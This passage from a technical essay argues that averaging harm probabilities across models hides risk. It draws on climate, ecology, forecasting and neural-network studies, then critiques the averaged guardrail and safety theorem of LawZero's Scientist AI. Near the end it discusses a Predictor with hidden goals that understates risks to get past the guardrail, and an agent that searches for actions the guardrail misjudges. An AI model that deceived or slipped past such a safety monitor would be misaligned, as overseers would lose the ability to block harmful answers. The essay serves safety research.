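The highest probability in a set depends on which models the evaluator includes. Suppose she adds a fourth model to the three in the earlier table, with a weight of 0.1% and a 95% probability of harm. The average rises only from 5.3% to 5.4%, but the highest probability rises from 60% to 95%. The cutoff $\alpha$ is meant to exclude such models, but its effect depends on how she divides the models. If she splits the original third model into ten versions, each with a weight of 0.5% and a 60% risk, then $\alpha=0.01$ excludes all ten, and the highest probability falls to 10% while the average stays the same. She can reduce this problem by grouping models with similar risks before applying the cutoff.

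If the true model is missing from the list, the guarantees fail, because the true risk can be higher than the risk in every listed model. This is no reason to prefer the average, because it can't exceed the highest listed risk either. Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations of the data, much as people reason cautiously about what could go wrong without a complete theory of the world.

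Averaging does take less computation. An evaluator can estimate an average from a random sample of models, but the sample can easily miss the model that determines the worst case. If a dangerous model has a weight of 1%, a sample of 100 models drawn according to their weights has a 37% chance of leaving it out. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior weights alone. They suggest training a neural network in advance to do the slow part of the calculation, so that the guardrail can search quickly for a cautious theory. The network would make errors, and the AI system proposing the actions might learn to exploit them.

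### Four numbers instead of one

An evaluator with thousands of models can't list every answer, but she can report more than the average. Let $e_i=q_i-p_i$ be the effect of the action on the probability of harm in model $M_i$, under do(a) and relative to abstaining. Four numbers summarize the spread:

- the averaged effect, $\sum_i w_i e_i$;
- the mean absolute effect, $\sum_i w_i|e_i|$;
- the largest effect in either direction, $\max_i |e_i|$;
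- the posterior weight of the models in which the action raises the risk by more than a chosen threshold.

In the table, the effects are in percentage points and the threshold is 5 points. The last row describes an action that has no effect in models with a combined weight of 99% and raises the risk by 90 points in a model with a weight of 1%.

| Action | Averaged effect | Mean absolute effect | Largest effect | Weight above threshold |
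|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect in any model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancelling example (models A and B) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Plant shutdown | −5.5 | 5.5 | 10 | 0% |
| Unlikely but severe effect | +0.9 | 0.9 | 90 | 1% |

The averaged effect is the same for the first two actions, but the other three numbers distinguish them. For the cancelling example, the evaluator would report that acting leaves the averaged risk unchanged at 20%, that it changes the risk by 20 points in each of the two models, and that it makes harm more likely in models with half of the weight. The difference between the zero change in the averaged risk and the 20-point change in each model shows how much cancels.

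Splitting a model into several versions doesn't change any of the four numbers if the evaluator computes the largest effect over the whole list. If she computes it over a plausible set, she should state the value of $\alpha$, because a higher value could remove the 90-point effect in the last row. The fourth number depends on the threshold, so she should fix the threshold before she sees the effects. In the cancelling example, the number is 50% at any threshold below 20 points and zero at any threshold of 20 points or more.

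## What averaging gained and lost in climate science, ecology, forecasting and machine learning

In climate science and forecasting, averaging has improved accuracy but removed properties that the individual models or forecasters share. Averaged rainfall maps lose the severe drying that almost every climate model predicts, and averaged forecasts lose the reliability of the individual forecasters. Two well-known failures, one in ecology and one in machine learning, look similar but have other causes. The ecologists averaged numbers that mean different things in different models, and the neural networks had parameters that their training data left undetermined.

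### Rainfall maps that average the drying away

Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, examined the 23 climate models behind the projections in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's Fourth Assessment Report. For each model and each point on the map, they calculated how much local rainfall changes per degree of global warming between 1900 and 2100. Almost every model shows annual rainfall falling by more than 15% per degree somewhere on land, and dry-season rainfall by more than 20%. The average of the models' maps shows no drying that severe.

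The models put the worst drying in different places, and in some areas they disagree about whether rainfall will rise or fall. Suppose one model predicts 20% less rain in the north and no change in the south, while an equally plausible model predicts the reverse. The average map shows 10% less rain in both regions. If a crop fails once rainfall drops by 15%, it survives everywhere on the average map, although each model predicts that it will fail in one region. Knutti and colleagues call such maps potentially misleading because plants have thresholds beyond which they die.

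The averaged belief avoids this fault because both models assign probability 1 to one of the regions losing 20% of its rain, so their average does too. The map loses this information because it gives only the expected change at each point, much as the single averaged harm rate leaves out the uncertainty about which rate is right. When Knutti and colleagues averaged the models' distributions of rainfall change across the land surface instead of their maps, the resulting distribution was about 50% wider. They conclude that if one of the models is right and nobody knows which, the expected size of the changes is 50% larger than the average map suggests.

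An average map can also break a relationship between variables that holds in every model. If $y = x^2$ in every model, and two models give (1, 1) and (3, 9), their average is (2, 5), which no model allows. Here too, the averaged distribution still assigns probability 1 to $y = x^2$.

At a single location, however, even the averaged belief can lack a property that every model has, because predictions of more rain and less rain can cancel out, as the effects of the network patch did.

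The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) addresses this by marking model agreement on its maps. In the simpler of its two schemes, diagonal lines cover places where fewer than 80% of the models agree on the direction of change. The more detailed scheme also takes natural variability into account:

| Models whose change exceeds natural variability | Models that agree on direction | Marking |
|---|---|---|
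| At least 66% | At least 80% | None (robust signal) |
| Fewer than 66% | Any share | Diagonal lines (no change or no robust signal) |
| At least 66% | Fewer than 80% | Crossed lines (conflicting signals) |

Crossed lines let a reader distinguish a place where large changes cancel from one where the models predict little change. But the scheme treats each location separately, so it can't show a drying that different models put in different places. In the two-region example, each region changes in only one of the two models, so both regions would get diagonal lines even though both models predict a severe drying somewhere.

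Averaging does make climate models more accurate. Their average usually matches observations of the present climate better than any single model does. For surface temperature, Knutti and colleagues measured how the typical local error shrinks as the number of models grows. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and the error hardly changed after ten. If each model has a typical error of $\sigma$ and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of an average of $n$ models is

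$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Knutti and colleagues found that about half of the error would remain even after averaging infinitely many climate models of the same quality, because many models misrepresent the same processes. A correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors roughly reproduces this result. If each model's error has standard deviation σ, the error of the average falls to 0.63σ with five models, 0.57σ with ten and 0.53σ with 22, but never below 0.5σ. With independent errors, 22 models would reduce it to 0.21σ. Knutti and colleagues also found that averaging a few good models worked better than averaging all of them.

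This gain concerns today's temperatures, while the loss concerns future extremes of rainfall, so we can't subtract one from the other. Present-day observations are also little help in identifying which model projects the future correctly. In most places, a model's accuracy in reproducing current temperature explains less than 20% of the differences in projected warming. For decisions that depend on extremes, Knutti and colleagues favor considering a broad range of outcomes. They suggest that presenting a few separate models as alternatives may sometimes be more useful than averaging them.

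### Regression coefficients that change their meaning

Ecologists often fit many regression models to the same data, each with a different set of predictors, and average the coefficients. They usually weight the models using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Cade (2015), in *Model averaging and muddled multimodel inferences*, argues that when predictors are correlated, the averaged coefficients are not valid estimates of each predictor's effect.

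An invented example with land cover shows why. Suppose all the land in a district is sagebrush, cropland or forest, in shares $s$, $c$ and $f$ that sum to one. One model predicts the number of grouse as $10s+6c$. Another uses forest instead of cropland and predicts $6+4s-6f$. Since $c=1-s-f$, the two formulas always give the same number. But the coefficient for sagebrush is 10 in the first model, where it measures the gain from replacing forest with sagebrush, and 4 in the second, where it measures the gain from replacing cropland with sagebrush. The average of the two coefficients, 7, measures neither gain correctly.

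The averaged coefficients still predict correctly here because the formulas are linear. With equal weights they give $3+7s+3c-3f$, which also equals $10s+6c$. In many models of animal counts, however, the linear formula gives the logarithm of the expected count. If two such models predict 2 and 18 birds, averaging their predictions gives 10, but averaging their coefficients gives 6, the geometric mean. Cade also objects to this practice, and to measuring a predictor's importance by adding up the weights of the models that include it.

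Cade's main example is a published method for predicting where the greater sage-grouse lives in Colorado. He did not have the original data, so he simulated data with a similar pattern. His simulation can show that the problem is possible, but not how often it misleads ecologists in practice. He still calls for an end to all three practices.

A reply, *Does model averaging make sense?*, reruns Cade's simulated example. It accepts that land-cover shares cause problems but argues that averaging correctly shows that the data provide little information about the coefficient's exact value. This is a good defense if the coefficient means the same thing in every model. In the grouse example, though, both values are known exactly, so the spread from 4 to 10 does not come from a lack of data.

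Averaging the predictions would have avoided the problem, because the two grouse models make the same predictions and averaging leaves them unchanged. The mistake of averaging the coefficients resembles averaging the risk of harm across models that define harm differently. Ecologists can therefore keep any accuracy they gain from averaging predictions without averaging coefficients.

### Calibrated forecasters with an uncalibrated average

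A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as her forecasts imply. For example, it rains on 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated if the weights are fixed and at least two are positive. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora with an earlier version for density forecasts, and Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera with a related result for discrete ones.

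Suppose an event happens half the time. Two forecasters each see a different clue that is right 80% of the time, and the clues' errors are independent. Each forecaster gives the event an 80% chance if her clue points to it and 20% if it doesn't, so each is calibrated.

| Forecasts | Share of occasions | Average forecast | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
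| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

As with the two evaluators' independent tests, averaging doesn't account for two agreeing clues being stronger evidence than one, so the average's high forecasts are too low and its low forecasts are too high. It is still more accurate than either forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.131 compared with 0.160 for each of them. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better.

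The gain and the loss have the same source. Let $y$ be the outcome, $p_1$ and $p_2$ the forecasts, and $p=wp_1+(1-w)p_2$ their average. Expanding the squares gives

$$E[(y-p)^2]=w\,E[(y-p_1)^2]+(1-w)\,E[(y-p_2)^2]-w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

The last term is how much the average improves on the forecasters' own scores, and it grows with their disagreement. Now consider calibration. For a calibrated forecast, $y-p$ averages zero on the occasions that share any given forecast, so $E[p(y-p)]=0$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are calibrated, then $E[p_1y]=E[p_1^2]$ and $E[p_2y]=E[p_2^2]$, and so

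$$E[p(y-p)]=w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

This quantity is zero only if the forecasters always agree or one of them has all the weight, which proves the theorem. It equals the improvement in the Brier score, 0.029 in the example. It is positive because events happen more often than the average forecast probability when that probability is high, and less often when it is low.

Given a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, one can correct the average by passing it through a fitted curve, as Ranjan and Gneiting do. Changing the average forecasts to 94%, 50% and 6% would lower the Brier score further, to 0.118. Without this correction, the loss of calibration can affect decisions. If the event is a harm, a guardrail that blocks actions with a forecast risk above 10% would block actions whose true risk is 6%, because their averaged forecast is 20%.

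This theorem doesn't conflict with the Bayesian's claim that her own averaged belief is calibrated. Let $p$ be her probability for event $Y$ after seeing data $D$. Many different data sets could lead her to the same $p$. Under her prior, the probability of $Y$ across all of them is

$$P(Y\mid p)=E\big[P(Y\mid D)\mid p\big]=p$$

The theorem assumes that every forecast is calibrated for the same events. Candidate models don't meet this condition, because each is calibrated only if it is the right one. Before any tests, a Bayesian with equal weights on the low-rate and high-rate models expects harm in 5.05% of first deployments, so she considers forecasts of 0.1% and 10% uncalibrated and the average correct. Her weights also change with the data. If she saw both forecasters' clues, she would update on them together and reach 94%, not 80%.

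Fixed-weight averaging therefore loses calibration even when every candidate model is calibrated, while Bayesian model averaging keeps it as long as the prior is right. If most real systems have the high rate, harm will happen more often than her forecasts imply.

### Neural networks and unfamiliar inputs

In Bayesian terms, each setting of a neural network's many adjustable parameters is a candidate model. Ordinary training looks for a single setting with high posterior probability, while a Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings drawn from the posterior.

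Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared a Bayesian average of neural networks with a single fitted network on image recognition, using a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. On ordinary test images, the Bayesian average was over 5 percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, which people could still recognize, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network. Another test used photographs of house numbers and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits. With one of the two network designs, the Bayesian average was almost 20 points less accurate than the single network.

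Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to parameters that the training data leave undetermined. In the handwritten digits, for example, the corner pixels are always black, and the network receives black as zero. The parameter $v$ that multiplies a corner pixel therefore has no effect on any training prediction, so the likelihood is the same for every value of $v$. If the prior treats $v$ as independent of the other parameters, the posterior for $v$ is the same as its prior. Ordinary training sets $v$ to its most probable prior value, zero, and the network ignores the pixel. The Bayesian networks instead have random values of $v$, which disturb their predictions if noise brightens the corner of a test image.

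One might expect the disturbances to cancel, since $v$ is positive as often as negative. In a linear model they do. But these networks replace negative signals with zero, so only the positive ones get through. If $v$ has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\alpha$, and the pixel's value is $x>0$, a unit that receives only this pixel has an average output of

$$E[\max(0,vx)]=\frac{\alpha x}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,\alpha x$$

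The same problem arises whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout the training data. Noise tends to break such patterns, but rotating or shifting an image mostly preserves them. The Bayesian networks performed much better under those changes. A very small training set also leaves many parameters undetermined. With 50 training images, the Bayesian average was 53.4% accurate and the single network 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both were at about 90%.

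Averaging more of the sampled networks generally improved accuracy. Under one type of noise, it rose from 85.3% with 10 networks to 91.3% with 1,200. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, also held up well. When Izmailov and colleagues brightened or fogged the digits, an ensemble of ten stayed above 90% accuracy, while one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing. The Bayesian failures came from the networks being averaged, some of which react badly to noise. Nothing in the training data lowers the weight of those networks under Bayes' rule.

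As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that keeps parameters close to zero when they apply to input combinations that barely vary in training. This prior made the Bayesian networks competitive with deep ensembles in several tests, although they still did worse than the single network on some damaged images. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well, so predictions become less certain for unfamiliar cases. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on simulated and real data.

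The more exact Bayesian average sometimes stays accurate on unfamiliar inputs. In one comparison in *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), it had smaller errors than the approximations that require less computation, but it became overconfident.

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested nine approximations that need less computation on a practical task, identifying sleep stages from electrical recordings of rodents. They trained two network designs on 169 recordings of ordinary mice, then tested them on similar mice and on five groups that differed in genes, laboratory or species. The table gives macro F1, an accuracy score that counts every sleep stage equally, for the single fitted network and the best of the nine methods.

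| Network and test data | Single network | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, similar mice | 89.7 | 91.9 |
| U-Sleep, five other groups | 76.0 | 82.5 |
| CNN-GRU, similar mice | 90.5 | 91.9 |
| CNN-GRU, five other groups | 77.1 | 79.7 |

Averaging helped more on the unfamiliar groups, the opposite of what Izmailov and colleagues found with the pixelated images. The strongest methods overall averaged ten separately trained networks, as deep ensembles do. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of averaging because it shows only the best of nine methods. One of the others made no difference, and another slightly lowered the U-Sleep score on the unfamiliar groups. Four of those groups had only four to eight recordings each.

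Averaging often reduced the single network's overconfidence, though some methods became underconfident. Averaging did not help predict where two human experts would disagree about a sleep stage. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the single networks' uncertainty scored about 0.75, and the averaging methods' uncertainty scored between 0.71 and 0.77. Sørensen and colleagues then split the uncertainty into disagreement among the networks and uncertainty within each network, but neither part predicted the experts' disagreements consistently better than the total.

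## The Scientist AI guardrail and its single averaged harm estimate

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. It would use a single probability of harm, averaged over many causal models of the world, to block harmful answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, sets out the design and proves a theorem about its safety. The theorem measures danger with the same average, so it doesn't account for an increase in harm that the average hides.

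### How the guardrail gets its estimate

The core of the system is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and a context and estimates the probability that the statement is true. Most of its training data record only that somebody said something. A smaller part records facts, such as measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs. The Predictor has to explain why people say what they say, so it treats the truth of each claim as an unknown with its own probability. To justify separating what people say from what is true, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that if the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on ordinary text would repeat them, but the Scientist AI would mainly learn about the people who make them.

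Each candidate model is a causal model, a program that determines every variable from its direct causes and random noise. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one model is correct and give every model a positive prior probability, with higher probabilities for shorter programs. Training pushes the Predictor toward the averaged belief $P_n$, where $n$ is the number of observations.

Designers describe a harmful event $H$ in ordinary language. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of $H$ if the system releases it and if the system gives no answer. The guardrail withholds the answer when

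$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{release})) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{no answer})) \;\ge\; \alpha$$

Here $Q$ is the Predictor's estimate, $c$ is the context, and logit means log-odds. Bengio and colleagues give no value for the threshold $\alpha$. If the Predictor matches $P_n$ exactly, each term is the log-odds of a weighted average over causal models, and the weights are the same in both terms.

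To write out that average, an evaluator must first group the causal models. In this design, several models can be true at once because different programs can describe the same mechanisms. If two equivalent programs each have a probability of 60% and a rival has 40%, the probabilities add up to 160% and can't serve as weights. Counting the equivalent programs as one candidate gives weights of 60% and 40%. Bengio and colleagues say that equivalence can be subtle and that the system will have to learn it. For the guardrail, the groups must exclude one another, and the models within a group must agree about the risk of harm with and without the answer.

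### Releasing an answer that raises the odds ninefold

Bengio and colleagues don't work out how averaging affects the difference in log-odds. The calculations below apply the shrinkage result to their guardrail, using invented numbers. The threshold is 1.5, so the guardrail blocks any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by about 4.5 or more.

In the earlier example with baselines of 10% and 90%, a ninefold rise in the odds of harm gave an excess of 2.2 in each model but only 1.07 in the average, where the risk rose from 50% to 74.4%. The guardrail would therefore release an answer with these effects, but would withhold it if either model had all the weight.

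A baseline risk of 50% is unrealistic for most harms, but a small weight on a pessimistic model has the same effect when harm is otherwise rare. Suppose the baseline is 0.1% in models with 99% of the weight and 90% in models with the remaining 1%, and the answer again multiplies the odds of harm by 9 in every model. The averaged risk rises from 1.0% to 1.9%. The excess is 0.64, so the guardrail releases the answer. Without the pessimistic models, the excess would be 2.2 and the guardrail would withhold it.

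Those pessimistic models might describe a hostile agent already at work. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the evidence pointed to such an agent, the posterior would give its harms a high probability, so the guardrail would withhold more. This is right if the agent needs the answer to cause harm. If the agent would probably cause the harm anyway, the baseline is higher and the guardrail withholds less.

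Lowering the threshold to 1 would block the answer in the first example but not in the second. No positive threshold is low enough for every case, because the averaged excess approaches zero as one baseline moves toward 0 and the other toward 1. Bengio and colleagues recommend a conservative threshold to allow for errors in the Predictor's estimates, but averaging shrinks the excess even if those estimates match the posterior exactly.

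The guardrail can treat two nearly equal increases in averaged risk in opposite ways. In the second example, the answer adds 0.9 percentage points to the risk of harm and the guardrail allows it. Without the pessimistic models, the answer would add 0.8 points and the guardrail would block it. This inconsistency remains even if, as a defender of averaging could argue, the increase is the right figure to weigh against the answer's benefits. Adding a limit on the increase in percentage points would catch the first example, where the answer adds 24 points, and would need no further estimates, but it would not catch effects that cancel.

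### When "harm" has several meanings

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the Scientist AI doesn't need a mathematical definition of harm. If a description of harm has several interpretations, the estimate moves away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected." *Safety from Honesty* similarly claims that a hazardous interpretation by itself pushes the guardrail toward withholding.

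The claim holds when harm is rare under every interpretation. Suppose the harmful event is "a user suffers serious distress", which has two equally plausible interpretations. Under the strict one, which covers only medical emergencies, the answer raises the risk from 0.1% to 10%, an excess of 4.7 in natural log-odds. Under the loose one, the answer makes no difference.

| Risk on the loose reading | Averaged risk, without and with the answer | Excess log-odds | Guardrail |
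|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% and 5.05% | 3.97 | Withholds |
| 90% | 45.05% and 50% | 0.20 | Releases |

In the second row, the ambiguity moves the estimate toward the middle with or without the answer, and the difference between the two estimates almost disappears. In the interview, Bengio describes the guardrail as a limit on the probability of harm itself. Such a limit would reject this answer at 50%, but would probably reject harmless answers too, since the risk is 45% even if the system says nothing.

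Bengio also says that the system can estimate how reliable its answers are and reject questions it can't answer reliably. This helps with errors in approximating the posterior but doesn't reveal disagreement among the causal models, because a Predictor that had calculated their average perfectly could report it with no margin of error even if the models disagreed.

### What the safety theorem bounds

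The theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with goals of its own. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), imitating people and seeking users' approval can give AI systems goals that nobody intended. A Predictor with a harmful goal could understate risks to get dangerous answers past the guardrail.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with a system that never answers. The comparison covers the whole deployment and uses the posterior $P_n$. They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.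 Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \;\le\; C\,R$$

The proof works because averaging preserves an upper bound. The probability of danger within each band is at most $CR$, so the weighted average over the bands is also at most $CR$. For example, if at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this share by at most 100, the overall probability of danger is at most one in 10,000.

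Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Without independence, the share could be far larger. If one Predictor in a million had a single false belief that caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be at least one in a million. Multiplying the averaged failure rates of two safeguards that share a design flaw also wrongly assumes independence.

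An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. In the simplest case, a Predictor's deviation from the posterior points in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, of which $m$ matter for harm. On average, the harmful dimensions account for a fraction $m/d$ of the squared deviation. With $d=10{,}000$ and $m=100$, the average is 1%, and the chance that the fraction reaches 10% is below $10^{-313}$ by the appendix's formula. Bengio and colleagues warn that the result can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions along which the loss hardly changes, because many more Predictors can then make them.

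The reason for expecting $C$ to be small is consequence-invariance. Training must never reward a Predictor for what happens after the system releases its answers. To define this formally, Bengio and colleagues consider relabelings $\sigma$ of possible futures that change neither the past nor any prior probability, such as swapping heads and tails for a future fair coin. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if $Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x)$ for every such relabeling. Proposition 5.3 shows that the posterior has this property. Since $\sigma$ leaves the data $D_n$ unchanged and preserves the prior $P_0$,

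$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y,\,\sigma x,\,D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x,\,D_n)}=\frac{P_0(y,\,x,\,D_n)}{P_0(x,\,D_n)}=P_n(y \mid x)$$

In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and forecasting a rise makes a rise more likely. The prior treats up and down as interchangeable, so if a consequence-invariant Predictor gives a rise a probability of 70% when the number is 3, it must give a fall 70% when the number is −3. It therefore can't use its forecasts to drive the number toward 5 from every starting point. They acknowledge that it could still drive the number toward zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero unchanged. A partly trained Predictor's errors will usually break this symmetry, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training process, which must not favor one of two Predictors that differ only by such a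 swap.

None of this prevents shrinkage, because the posterior is itself consequence-invariant. Suppose the system only releases the ninefold answer with baselines of 10% and 90%, and $A_{\text{safe}}$ is also 1.5. The Predictor is not dangerous by the paper's definition, because the excess is 1.07 under the posterior, but the true excess is 2.2 whichever model is right.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards. They must also assume that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would stay within $A_{\text{safe}}$. Neither $R$ nor $C$ can be computed directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. LawZero adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the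 Predictor. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees also require training from scratch, so a company that fine-tuned an existing model would lose them.

### Asking about each explanation separately

The design may already contain a remedy for shrinkage and cancellation. It treats causal models, and hypotheses about how an answer might cause harm, as variables with probabilities. The system could therefore estimate the risk under each hypothesis, with and without the answer, and compare the two estimates before averaging.

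In the proposed design, a component called the Explainer proposes small sets of relevant hypotheses, the Predictor assesses whether they are true, and the system averages the resulting estimates. An evaluator could inspect those estimates before they are averaged. Bengio and colleagues also allow the system to use explicit, audited safety criteria based on the Predictor's harm estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly want predictions to pass through causal models that people can inspect.

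This would require several additions. The formal query language covers statements about the world but not causal models, although Bengio and colleagues say it can be extended. A complete causal model covers every variable and would be far too long to include in a question, so the system would have to use shorter hypotheses. These must be mutually exclusive, and each must determine how the answer affects harm. For the network patch, "the patch conflicts with other software" would meet the second requirement, but "the software is old" would not, because the patch could still either cause a conflict or repair a fault, and the estimate would again average over both cases.

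The Explainer would also need training to look for disagreement about an answer's effects, which Bengio and colleagues don't give it. They describe it as a way to save computation by concentrating on relevant hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses, the guardrail would need 40 estimates of harm and 20 weights, instead of two estimates.

These estimates must be accurate even for unlikely hypotheses. The paper argues that confident errors become rare among the questions the system receives in use, but this doesn't guarantee accuracy on questions it seldom receives, so designers would have to include such questions in training. Estimating what would happen if the system gave a particular answer is difficult even without added hypotheses, and Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem.

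Finally, the theorem would need a stricter definition of danger, for example that the excess log-odds exceed $A_{\text{safe}}$ in at least one group of causal models. The proof would still work if we keep the assumption that training raises the dangerous share by a limited factor. Every Predictor that counts as dangerous now would still count, because an excess within the limit in every model is also within it in the average, so the share $R$ couldn't fall. But if the posterior itself were dangerous by the new definition, successful training would produce a dangerous Predictor, and the theorem could give no useful bound. The guardrail would therefore also have to compare risks within each group.

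### Averaging first or comparing first

The group's 2024 paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, uses the highest probability of harm in any plausible model but doesn't compare it with the risk of abstaining. *Safety from Honesty* makes the comparison but averages the models first, and doesn't explain the change. A third option is to calculate the excess log-odds within each plausible model and use the highest value.

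The table applies all three to invented cases, with thresholds of 1.5 for excess log-odds and 10% for the probability of harm. Every model counts as plausible, and the weights are equal except in the second row.

| Effect of the answer | Averaged excess (2026) | Highest risk (2024) | Highest excess in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninefold odds, baselines 10% and 90% | 1.07, releases | 98.8%, blocks | 2.20, blocks |
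| Ninefold odds, baselines 0.1% (99% weight) and 90% (1% weight) | 0.64, releases | 98.8%, blocks | 2.20, blocks |
| Risk rises from 10% to 50% in one model, falls from 50% to 10% in the other | 0, releases | 50%, blocks | 2.20, blocks |
| Precautionary shutdown of the chemical plant | −0.37, releases | 30%, blocks | −0.44, releases |

The third option blocks the three answers that greatly increase the odds of harm in at least one model and allows the shutdown, which lowers the risk in both. Like the 2024 method, it depends heavily on which models count as plausible.

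The two papers' guarantees also differ. The 2024 bound limits the true risk of harm if the true model had enough prior weight. The 2026 theorem limits the chance that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous according to the posterior. One could use the 2026 argument as a reason to trust the Predictor's estimates and the 2024 approach to decide how cautiously to act on them.

### Criticism and replies

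Published criticism has focused on goals and feasibility, not on averaging. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that Bengio's method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. According to a comment on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI, a powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself. Something equivalent to persistent goals could then arise wherever its model of the world did not match reality, even if it had no hidden goals and never made an inaccurate prediction.

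Both criticisms came before the 2026 theorem. Bengio and colleagues now accept that the Predictor must model its own effects, and they treat each released answer as an intervention. They respond to the worry about goals by arguing that errors cause serious harm only if they are coordinated, and that training does nothing to coordinate them. This argument covers departures from the posterior but not a mismatch between the posterior and the world, which the theorem doesn't cover either.

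In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the research program, Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A system that reports only an averaged harm estimate fits that description. It honestly reports 74.4% but omits that the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 9 in every model.

Another criticism is that anyone could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal and then taking it. Bengio agrees and plans to build such an agent. He warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that an agent trained separately might learn to find actions that the guardrail misjudges. He proposes training the two together so that the agent doesn't exploit areas where the guardrail is uncertain. Joint training wouldn't remove the problem with averages. An agent that searched for useful actions with a low averaged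 excess could settle on actions whose effects cancel or shrink in the average. The guardrail would pass them even if its estimates were perfect, and measuring its uncertainty about those estimates wouldn't reveal the problem.
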